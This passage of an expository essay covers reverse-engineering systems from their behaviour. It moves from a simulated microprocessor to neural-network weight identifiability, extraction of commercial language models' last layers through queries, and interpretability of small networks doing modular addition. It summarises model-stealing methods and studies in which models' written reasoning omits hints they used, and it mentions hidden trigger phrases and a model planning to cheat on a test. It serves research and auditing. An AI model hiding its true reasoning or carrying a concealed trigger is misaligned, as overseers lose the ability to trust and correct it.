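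Bub's first move is sensible if we only want to know what we can determine from the evidence. Calude and colleagues did much the same when they merged the redundant states of an automaton. But a brain with one module differs from a brain with two, just as the four-state lamp differs from the two-state lamp. Someone who could examine the parts might discover which kind they had.

*Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology* raises a more practical objection. It argues that Bub has to merge more modules than he intended, because some graphs he wanted to keep apart also yield identical profiles. The extended rule leaves only three modules in Morton and Patterson's diagram. One of them would have to analyse letters, recognise whole words and convert letters into sounds. By Bub's other assumption, damage to this module should impair all the tasks that use it, but patients can lose one of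 these functions and keep the others. If Bub does have to extend his rule this way, his two assumptions don't fit the patients for whom neuropsychologists drew the diagram.

### A chip with every part on record

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few that have trouble only with video and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She now knows that computers need this card to display video, but she still doesn't know how computers work.

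Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a much more thorough version of this experiment in simulation. They used the MOS 6502, a processor found in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. It is made of transistors, switches that use a voltage at one terminal to control a current between two others. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording could run games on a simulation based on this wiring, record the state of every transistor at every moment and interfere with any of them.

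They could also check their findings against the known design. The processor reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. These signals might send numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that adds them. The adding unit consists of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

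Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time and started up each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. If the system failed to draw the first frame, they counted the game as lost. Damage to 1,565 of the transistors had no effect. Damage to any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

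No transistor in the chip is specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". These transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need before its first frame and the others didn't. If disabling one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stops only *Space Invaders*, this double dissociation supports the conclusion that starting the two games does not depend on exactly the same parts. It doesn't reveal a module for either game.

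The 1,565 transistors without an effect may still be needed to run the games. Jonas and Kording "lesioned" a transistor by forcing it to stay on, not by removing it, so a transistor that has to be on throughout start-up would show no effect even if no game could start without it. The test also couldn't detect damage that matters only later in a game.

Besides testing the effects of damage, they treated each change from off to on as if it were the firing of a nerve cell, and analysed the records as neuroscientists would. One of these analyses, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts.

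| Analysis | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Groups that store data, invert signals or control the registers | How these groups work together to carry out instructions |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong relationships for a few transistors | The transistors' actual roles, which had no direct connection with brightness |
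| Looking for joint activity in 64 transistors | Weak correlations in pairs, strong coordination overall | The simple way in which transistors interact |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that resemble those of brains | The flow of information, of which the rhythms are a by-product |
| Granger causality between regions | Some real influences, such as that of the decoder on the status bits, which record facts about results | The influence of the accumulator, a register that holds results, on other registers in *Pitfall* |
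| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes what it reads |

The first of these analyses did best. Jonas and Kording had already published it in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), presenting it as a success because computer architects would recognise the groups it found. By 2017 they called the same result "superficially impressive", since it fell far short of explaining how the processor works. The last analysis depended partly on knowing the answer, because Jonas and Kording found the match with the clock by comparing the six patterns with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew.

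Jonas and Kording concluded that current methods may fail to give neuroscientists a meaningful understanding of the brain, however much data they collect. Their result is weaker than Glymour's in one respect, because they found only that some popular methods did not uncover one known design, while Glymour proved that no method can separate certain architectures using deficits alone. The information needed to uncover the design was available, since the wiring and the behaviour of a transistor were enough to run the games.

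But being able to run the games on a simulation doesn't mean we understand the chip. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to the study, proposes that reverse engineering should produce a faithful summary that represents the computation correctly and concisely. A list of the chip's 3,510 transistors and their connections is correct but not concise. The study's analyses failed to produce concise descriptions such as "this part adds two numbers."

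### Replies to the chip experiment

One reply is that Jonas and Kording damaged transistors without a hypothesis to test. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study needed a prior theory of which structures do what, not more data. Jonas and Kording largely agree, writing that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

A hypothesis can make a single lesion much more informative. Suppose an investigator suspects that some transistors add binary numbers, and that one wire carries a 1 from the lowest digit to the next. If so, holding that wire at 0 should turn 1 + 1 into 0 and 3 + 1 into 2, but leave 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 4 unchanged. Few other hypotheses about the wire would predict exactly these errors, whereas almost any would fit the failure of *Donkey Kong* to start.

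The example also shows why games were a poor choice of task. Starting a game takes a long series of different operations, and whether a picture appears is very weak evidence of which one went wrong. Jonas and Kording granted that they would have learned more from damaging the processor if it had been repeating a single mathematical operation, but replied that neuroscientists face the same problem, because it is extremely hard to find behaviour that involves only one aspect of the brain.

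That is true, but neuropsychologists use more specific tests than whether a patient can read a newspaper. They choose words such as "yacht" and "dake" because a particular theory predicts that someone will be able to read one and not the other, and they study the errors. The chip experiment is therefore good evidence against the method of damaging parts at random and recording whether some complicated activity continues, but much weaker evidence against the reasoning behind the three-route diagram of reading.

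Other critics object that a chip is too unlike a brain. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He points out that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, whereas learning changes the brain's own connections. *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders* differ in the program held in memory, so lesions to the processor could not have revealed a part dedicated to either game. Learning to read, by contrast, changes the brain, and some parts may end up specialised for reading.

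Jonas and Kording replied that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has only one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and the simulation allows any experiment. This is a good answer on noise and access, and it explains why the failure to find the adders is worrying. It doesn't answer Sejnowski's point about software, and Jonas and Kording themselves say that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the processor.

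Experiments on animals suggest another approach. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes work by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues, who recorded nearly all the neurons of young zebrafish as the fish swam against an apparent current. They then used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons with similar activity. The fish mostly kept swimming, but differently. In one case they swam more often after losing cells in an area that researchers had thought important for swimming. The team also stimulated small groups of neurons to see which others responded.

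Benster argues that stimulation of this kind would work on a chip. An investigator could learn what one transistor does, then what a gate made of a few transistors does, then what an adder made of gates does. To do this for a brain, the investigator would have to know which neurons belong together, and nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy like this.

Sejnowski's other main point is that brains contain a great deal of redundancy, but redundancy makes lesions harder to interpret. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, another response to the chip study, criticises the assumption that damaging every part, one at a time, is enough to reveal what causes what. One alternative is to damage parts in combination and give each part a score called its Shapley value, which comes from game theory. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal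 functional contributions* explains the idea with an orchestra, where the other string players can usually cover for one missing violinist but everyone notices if the whole string section leaves.

A part's score is how much it improves performance when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the parts one by one to an empty system. For example, a device might work only if part C is present along with either A or B. Removing just A or just B has no effect, so single lesions make it seem that only C matters. But A completes a working device in one of the six possible orders, B in one and C in four, so their scores are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

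With three parts there are only eight combinations to test, but the 6502 has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors and 7.2 billion sets of three. Even an investigator with a perfect simulation therefore needs some idea of which parts might back each other up before deciding what to damage.

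## Neural networks known only through their answers

Jonas and Kording could read the state of every transistor in their chip and still struggled to explain how it worked. Users of a commercial AI model, by contrast, can only send it questions and study its answers, because the company keeps the weights secret. Mathematicians have proved that, for certain kinds of network, the answers determine almost everything about the weights, and experimenters have recovered the weights of small networks from their answers. They have recovered much less from large language models.

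### When the function fixes the weights

In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann studied networks with one hidden layer whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. He showed that if no smaller network of this type computes the same function as a given network, that function determines all the network's weights, apart from two kinds of change that don't affect the output. One is to reorder the hidden units. The other is to reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit, along with its constant, which works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example, 3·tanh(2x + 1) equals −3·tanh(−2x − 1).

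Charles Fefferman extended the result to networks of any depth. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, describe an unknown network in a black box that nobody may open. Someone who can observe its outputs for arbitrary inputs has, in principle, enough information to work out the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and all the weights, up to the same two changes. Fefferman published the full proof in 1994 as *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. It requires three conditions:

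- No weight is zero, so every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer.
- No unit's constant is zero, and no two constants in a layer have the same absolute value.
- If a unit feeds two units in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction p/q in which p and q are whole numbers and q is between 1 and 100D², where D is the number of units in that next layer.

The second condition rules out clones, which are units with the same incoming weights and the same constant. Two clones always have the same activation, so only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the network's output. Outgoing weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as 1 and 4.

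The third comes from Fefferman's method, which treats the input t as a complex number. A unit in the first layer that computes tanh(wt + θ) becomes infinite at evenly spaced points, πi/w apart. Their spacing gives the weight w and their position gives the constant θ, apart from a shared sign. In deeper layers the infinities cluster around those of the layer before, which reveals the depth. But the investigator sees the points from all the units together and has to sort them into evenly spaced sets. This can fail when the spacings are in a simple ratio. For example, if the points from two units alternate like the odd and even numbers, they form a single evenly spaced set that could equally have come from one unit.

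Weights picked at random almost certainly meet all three conditions. But Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, point out that practitioners would hardly call such networks typical today, since the conditions forbid missing connections and zero constants. They also show how much depends on the rule that the units apply. Let ρ(x) be 0 below 0, x between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1. Then

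ρ(x) − ½ρ(2x) − ½ρ(2x − 1) = 0

for every x. At x = 0.8, for instance, the terms are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Someone could add these three units to a network without changing a single answer, although no two of them are clones.

Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that there are other rules, arbitrarily close to ρ, for which excluding clones is enough to identify the network. Under such a rule, two networks that were indistinguishable under ρ would give different answers, but the differences could be too small to measure. Fefferman's theorem has a similar limitation because it assumes that the output is known exactly for every input. In practice, investigators have only finitely many rounded answers, and Moore proved for automata that finitely many answers always leave some other machine possible unless something else limits the candidates.

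### What a bend reveals

Most recovery experiments use networks whose units apply the rule max(0, z), like networks A and B in the exclusive-or example. Engineers call this rule ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Suppose a box with one input x gives 0 for every x up to 1, then 2 at x = 2 and 4 at x = 3. Its graph bends at 1, where the slope changes from 0 to 2. Either side of this equation would produce it:

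2·ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(2x − 2).

The unit on the left has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the unit on the right has these weights swapped. Any positive incoming weight c would work with an outgoing weight of 2/c. Queries therefore reveal the position of the bend and the change of slope, but not how the factor of 2 is divided between the layers. Someone who inspected the weights could see the division, but it matters as little to an explanation as the choice between metres and feet, because removing the unit has the same effect in every version.

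An investigator can't tell from the bend alone whether the unit is active above or below x = 1, because 2·ReLU(x − 1) equals 2·ReLU(1 − x) + 2x − 2. To rule out the second form, in which the unit is active below 1, the investigator has to know that nothing else in the network supplies the 2x − 2.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used bends to work out how units are arranged in layers. With two inputs, a first-layer unit switches on along a straight line in the plane. The line for a second-layer unit changes direction wherever it crosses a line from the first layer. For example, a network might have first-layer units h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and a second-layer unit ReLU(w·h₁ + h₂ − 1), with w positive. When x₁ is negative, h₁ is zero and the second-layer unit switches on along x₂ = 1. When x₁ and x₂ are both positive, it switches on along x₂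 = 1 − w·x₁. The line turns at x₁ = 0, which shows that the second-layer unit comes after h₁, and the angle of the turn gives the weight w.

They proved that, apart from some exceptional cases, this method can recover a ReLU network's layers and all its weights, up to the order and scaling of units, if the boundaries of every pair of connected units cross. If two connected units' boundaries don't cross, the weight between them may be impossible to determine. For example, if the later unit is always off when the earlier one is on, slightly changing that weight changes no output.

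Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings that can be recovered from the function, up to order and scaling. The title means that most architectures have some identifiable settings, not that most settings are identifiable. They also found whole regions where the weights can vary continuously without affecting the function, even though no unit could be removed without changing it. Sussmann's condition, that no smaller network could compute the same function, is therefore not enough to guarantee identifiability in deep ReLU networks. A trained network could lie in either kind of region, and the theorem doesn't establish which is more likely.

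The theorem does limit how many independent quantities the answers can determine. The maximum is the number of weights and constants minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one arbitrary scale. A network with 40 inputs, hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 units and one output has 1,151 weights and constants and 40 hidden units, so its answers can determine at most 1,111 independent quantities.

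### Recoveries checked against the true weights

These theorems matter more because some weights can be recovered in practice. Rolnick and Körding tested their method on small networks, some untrained and others trained to recognise handwritten digits or memorise a thousand random points. They recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers, and the second layer of those with two hidden layers. Once they had matched up the units and put the weights on a common scale, the recovered weights agreed very closely with the true ones. A small fraction of the second-layer weights sometimes remained undetermined, as the theory predicts.

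Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the weights as the secret key of a cipher. Their largest network, trained on the same kind of digits, had 128 hidden units and about 100,000 weights. They recovered it in under an hour with about three million queries, and the largest error in any weight was about 1.4 billionths. They also recovered a smaller network with three hidden layers to within about 7 billionths.

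This was a very direct check. The experimenters inferred hidden parts from behaviour, then looked inside and found what they had inferred. But they started with a lot of information. They knew the number of layers and units, could submit any numbers as inputs, and received the outputs at very high precision. They also knew that every unit was a ReLU, which their method requires.

By September 2026, researchers no longer needed to know a network's layout in advance. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the architecture and weights of every network they tried. Their method detects wrong guesses about a layer's width. In one network, the last hidden layer had ten units. When they assumed fewer than ten, the best fit to the answers left an error of at least 0.0002, but with ten the error fell below a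 trillionth. In three of their runs, however, they supplied the side on which each unit is active instead of recovering it. The networks were still small and fully connected, and the largest they report in detail had two hidden layers of 64 units and about 55,000 weights.

Language models are transformers, which alternate layers like those above with attention layers. An attention layer replaces the list of numbers for each token with a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on a score for each pair of tokens. Researchers have begun to study these components separately. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention in a simplified setting and, by its own account, has no immediate practical implications. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) studies one of the other layers of a transformer,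 but its experimenters choose that layer's input and see its output directly. Users of a complete model can do neither, so they would need access to the model's internals to run the experiment.

Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proves that the function that a stack of attention layers computes usually determines the attention scores. It doesn't determine the two matrices whose product gives each score, just as 6 could come from 2 × 3 or 1 × 6. If one layer gives every token the same list of numbers, however, averaging in later layers has no effect, so no one can find those layers' scores by querying the network.

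A proof that scores are identifiable can be of no help to an experimenter whose answers are rounded, because the scores' effect on the output may be too small to detect. With four layers and inputs close to zero, the last layer's scores first affect the output through terms of degree 55. Halving such inputs therefore makes the effect about 36 million billion times smaller (2⁵⁵ ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁶). Konda studied attention alone. Real transformers also add each layer's input to its output, which helps to keep the tokens distinct, so these numbers don't carry over to commercial models.

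### One layer of a commercial model

In 2024 researchers recovered exact information about commercial language models from their answers for the first time. A language model's last layer turns a list of h numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The length h, called the hidden dimension, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, so the scores can't all vary independently. For example, if h is 2 and the hidden numbers are a and b, the last layer might score three tokens as a, b and a + b. The third score is then the sum of the other two, whatever the question. An outsider with enough lists of scores can find such regularities and count how many numbers can vary independently.

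In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried this on models with public weights and then, with OpenAI's permission, on five of its commercial models.

| Model | Hidden dimension found | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 757 | Public value is 768 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,047 | Public value is 2,048 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | Public value is 8,192 |
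| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI babbage-002 | 1,536 | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo | Withheld at OpenAI's request | Confirmed by OpenAI |

For ada and babbage, they also recovered the whole last layer, for under 20 dollars in total. They could determine it only up to a change of coordinates, meaning they could not tell which mixtures of the h numbers the model stores. After they aligned the coordinates, the typical error was below 0.0007.

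GPT-2 Small was designed with 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757. Inputs and outputs cannot reveal the spare dimensions, just as they cannot reveal redundant states in an automaton. A measurement can also be too high. In a test of possible defences, the same researchers added random numbers to GPT-2 Small's last layer so that it appeared to have 1,024 dimensions. An outsider who measures the dimension of a closed model therefore assumes that its owner has not disguised it, and OpenAI's confirmation partly took the place of inspecting the model directly.

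OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to prevent such measurements or make them more expensive. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper for evidence of a bottleneck, where the model compresses its information into fewer numbers. Finding one would give information about the size of a layer but would not reveal its weights.

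### Why the exact weights would not be an explanation

Someone who recovered every weight of a commercial model would be able to run it but not yet explain it. Its owner is already in that position, and Jonas and Kording were in a similar one with their chip.

The symmetries show more precisely why weights can't be interpreted on their own. Large incoming weights don't make a unit in a ReLU network important, because multiplying them by 100 and dividing the outgoing weights by 100 changes nothing the network computes. Any good explanation has to remain true after such changes. The same holds for the last layer of a language model, where the individual coordinates can be mixed without changing the scores. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), under standard assumptions, two models with the same behaviour have final-layer activations that differ only by a change of coordinates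 and a shift. This result covers only the final layer, and the models may compute those activations in different ways.

A recovered copy would still be useful, since an investigator could silence its units one at a time. If the copy differs from the original only in the order and scale of its units, silencing one would have the same effect as silencing its counterpart in the original. But a copy from one of Grillo and Montúfar's ambiguous regions might match every answer and still respond differently when units are silenced. A copy trained only to imitate the answers is an even less reliable guide to the original's internal workings, since the two may differ as network A differs from network B.

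### What outsiders can say about closed models

Konda's criterion is that one can infer an internal property of a network from the function it computes only if every candidate network that computes that function has the property. Few interesting properties of a closed language model meet this criterion. Outsiders can measure what the model does on the questions they ask and estimate how often it makes a certain kind of mistake. They can also rule out some mechanisms, such as a table of ready-made answers, which would be too large to store.

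They can't rule out a rare exception, such as a secret phrase that changes the model's behaviour. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token phrases, far more than the number of sequences for the two-button lock. A correct answer also doesn't show how the model found it.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a way around this problem. The model takes this text as input while producing each later token, so the text can affect the answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if a calculation takes more successive steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. An investigator can test whether the model uses a written result by editing it. If changing a partial sum from 12 to 13 changes the final answer by 1, the model was using that sum. If the answer stays the same, the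 model may have ignored the sum or worked it out again.

But written reasoning can leave out what most influenced the answer. To produce each token, the network computes a vast number of activations that don't appear in the text. Training can also favour text that people find convincing, whether or not it describes those activations. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). This made the models choose (A) more often, but the plausible justifications they wrote didn't mention the pattern.

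In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into the questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the rates may well have changed, but the reason for caution remains. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) still treats written reasoning as an imperfect view of the computation. A model can also give a wrong account of how it reached an answer, for example by describing the schoolbook method of addition after adding in some other way.

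I would therefore treat a model's written reasoning as a detective treats a witness's statement. If a model writes that it intends to cheat on a test and then cheats, the text is good evidence that it planned to, because the text was available to guide what it did next. If the text contains no such plan, that is much weaker evidence that there was none. Outsiders may not even see all of the reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users only a summary.

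Evaluators depend on the companies for better evidence. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should be able to examine a model's weights and activations and see how its developers trained it. Such access seems to help in practice. In one audit of a model with a planted objective, the only team that missed the objective was the one without the weights or training data. OpenAI knew whether the hidden dimension measured for gpt-3.5-turbo was right, but everyone else, without such access, has to take the word of OpenAI and the researchers.

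Outsiders may soon be able to study more than a model's answers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed evaluators from outside organisations. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator inside a company could read a model's unabridged reasoning and the company's internal test results, which would be better evidence of what the model does. To test a claim about how the model does it, the evaluator would also need permission to record and change the model's activations.

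## Small neural networks: every part readable, several explanations

Researchers who train their own networks can record and change activations without a company's permission. They can also choose a task that people already understand, so they have some idea of what to look for inside. In 2023 one team explained in detail how a small network adds two numbers. Another team soon found that similar networks can add them in a different way, and in 2025 a third showed that a network with only a handful of units can have thousands of explanations that pass standard tests.

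### Adding numbers by adding angles

The task was addition modulo 113. The network received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to add them, subtracting 113 if the total was 113 or more. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of 113.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one attention layer and one layer of 512 ReLU units. They showed it only 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network quickly memorised these but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to answer nearly all of the others correctly, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Memorised sums would not help with new ones, so the network must have found a more general method.

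The team proposed that the network adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour spans 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so 9 + 5 gives 2 o'clock.

The network stores each number as a position on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle. It can find the position of the sum by multiplying these coordinates:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
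sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is the position of 2. The network then gives each possible answer, at angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). The right answer scores 1, its neighbours (1 and 3) score 0.87, and the answer on the opposite side of the clock (8) scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so the runner-up would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses five circles at once. On the first, each number is 14 places further round than the number before it, and on the others it is 35, 41, 42 or 52 places further. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle, because 8 × 14 is 112, one place short of a full turn. But if all five circles count equally, its total score is only 1.40, while the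 right answer's is 5.

### Reading the weights, then changing them

Nanda and colleagues first looked at the list of 128 values that the network uses to represent each of the 113 numbers. If the numbers lie at equal steps round a circle, these values rise and fall like waves as the number increases. Only six of the 56 possible wave frequencies had any noticeable strength, and the later layers used five of those. Unrelated values would have contained all 56 frequencies.

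They then examined the weights that turn the 512 units' activations into scores. Ten weighted combinations of units, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles, accounted for almost all of these weights. The cosine or sine of A + B explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in each combination of activations. Most units could also be understood individually, since for 433 of the 512, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle explained over 85 per cent of the variation.

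Such patterns could still be by-products, like the rhythms in Jonas and Kording's chip, so the team also changed the network and measured its loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units' activations with the values from the formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten combinations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five circles' waves in the scores | 0.00000007 |
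| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten combinations | 5.27 |

Without the ten combinations, the network did worse than one that gave all 113 answers the same probability, which would have a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores also raised the loss a good deal. Three of the simplifications lowered the loss, so whatever the explanation leaves out of the scores seems to be noise that makes the network perform worse.

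The explanation also could not be adjusted much to fit the data. The weighted sum of cosines has only five adjustable numbers, one for each circle, yet it explains 95 per cent of the variation in 1.4 million scores. Nanda and colleagues were in the same position as the reader of Descartes's coded letter, who had few possible shifts to choose from and a long page to decipher.

Having found the five circles in the finished network, the researchers could look for them at earlier stages of its training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, when accuracy on new sums hardly changed, the network was already building up the circles. Over the next 4,600 passes it shed the memorised answers, and only then did accuracy jump. The sudden improvement came at the end of a gradual process that nobody could have seen from the answers alone.

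### A rival that averages

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. Some networks placed the numbers on circles and added their angles, a method the paper calls the Clock. Others also used circles but took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. The paper calls this method the Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle, divided into slices.

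In the earlier example of 9 + 5, the midpoint between (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, −0.25). It lies at an angle of 210°, 0.5 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, or 2 o'clock as before. This works because the midpoint's angle is always either half the sum of the two original angles or exactly opposite to that. Doubling removes this 180° difference, since twice 180° is a full turn.

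The method works less well when two numbers are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is nearer the centre. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is on the rim, and the midpoint for 9 + 5 is halfway in. The midpoints for 10 + 4, 9 + 3 and 11 + 5 are all at the centre, even though their answers differ. On a circle of 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

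Zhong and colleagues think a network's design affects which method it learns. The Clock needs multiplication, which an attention layer can perform. The Pizza needs only absolute values, and two ReLU units can produce one, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The researchers compared a standard transformer with one whose attention layer always gave the two numbers equal weight. Both networks added perfectly, so their answers could not show which method either used, but the two methods lead to different predictions about other features of the networks.

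The Pizza multiplies the right answer's score by |cos((A − B)/2)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Sums with the same difference between the two numbers should therefore have similar scores. The typical spread of scores among such sums, divided by the spread among all sums, was 0.17 for the network with equal weights and 0.85 for the standard one.

The methods also respond differently to small shifts in the position of one number. A network that uses only the midpoint should respond the same way whichever number is shifted. In the Clock, the effect of shifting one number depends on where the other is, so the responses generally differ. The network with equal weights scored 99 per cent and the standard one 33 per cent on a measure where 100 per cent means the two responses always point in the same direction.

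Finally, the researchers removed all but one circle from the representation of the numbers. The equal-weights network's accuracy fell to 33 per cent overall, and to zero for pairs of numbers certain distances apart, as expected if their midpoints were too near the centre. The Pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variation in that network's scores, while the Clock formula explained only 75 per cent. In the standard network, accuracy did not depend on the difference between the numbers.

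Together, these results make a strong case that the two networks work differently. Someone who never looked inside the network could have measured the spread of the scores, provided they could see all 59 scores and not just the winning answer. As with Ashby's boxes, what an outsider can find out depends on which outputs they can record.

The Pizza formula also provides a check on the earlier explanation. If Nanda's network had been averaging, the Clock formula could have explained only about 81 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. It explained 95 per cent, which counts against averaging. (The Clock formula can match the factor |cos((A − B)/2)| only by its average, 2/π, and the mean square of that factor is ½, so the predicted proportion is (2/π)² ÷ ½ = 8/π², or about 81 per cent.)

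Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between its levels in the two designs and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on the width of the network. But neither method covers most of the networks they trained. By their strict standard, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and in networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the details of how these networks add for later work.

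### Different descriptions of one network

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 12 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4 is 10. Since 59 is prime, it has no divisors to use in this way, but a network can approximate the method. In one of Zhong's Pizza networks, the paper describes units whose activations repeat 15 times over the 59 numbers, or about once every 3.93. A unit that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, so it roughly registers a remainder after division by 4. Other groups of units repeat at other rates, and together the groups single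 out one answer. The paper finds the same pattern in a Clock network.

I don't think this conflicts with the earlier results. Both networks narrow down the answer with several overlapping cycles, but they combine the two numbers differently within each cycle. That difference doesn't matter for explaining why such networks need several circles, but it does matter for predicting the effect of shifting one number's position.

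The choice of description can also hide a mechanism, even when researchers can read every weight. Researchers who studied multiplication modulo a prime found networks that seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113, argues that they had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and one can multiply numbers by adding their exponents. Since 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth, their product is the ninth power. The powers repeat after six steps, so the ninth power equals the third, which is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 4 × 5 is 20, which leaves 6 when divided by 7. When the paper arranges the 112 non-zero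 numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain and the network turns out to be adding on circles again.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Some researchers require more of an explanation than a good fit. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a method called compact proofs, which uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

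For addition, suppose the Clock formula always scores the right answer higher than any other by at least some margin m. If we can prove that the network's scores always differ from the formula's by less than m/2, the network must always choose the right answer. If we can prove this bound for 90 per cent of the sums, the network's accuracy is at least 90 per cent.

This network is small enough to test on all 12,769 sums, which would give its exact accuracy but explain nothing about how it works. Researchers want a proof that takes much less computation and still gives a figure close to the true accuracy. Reducing the computation tends to make the figure less close, but a good explanation lets researchers do better on both. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Jason Gross and colleagues showed in 2024 that more faithful explanations lead to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees.

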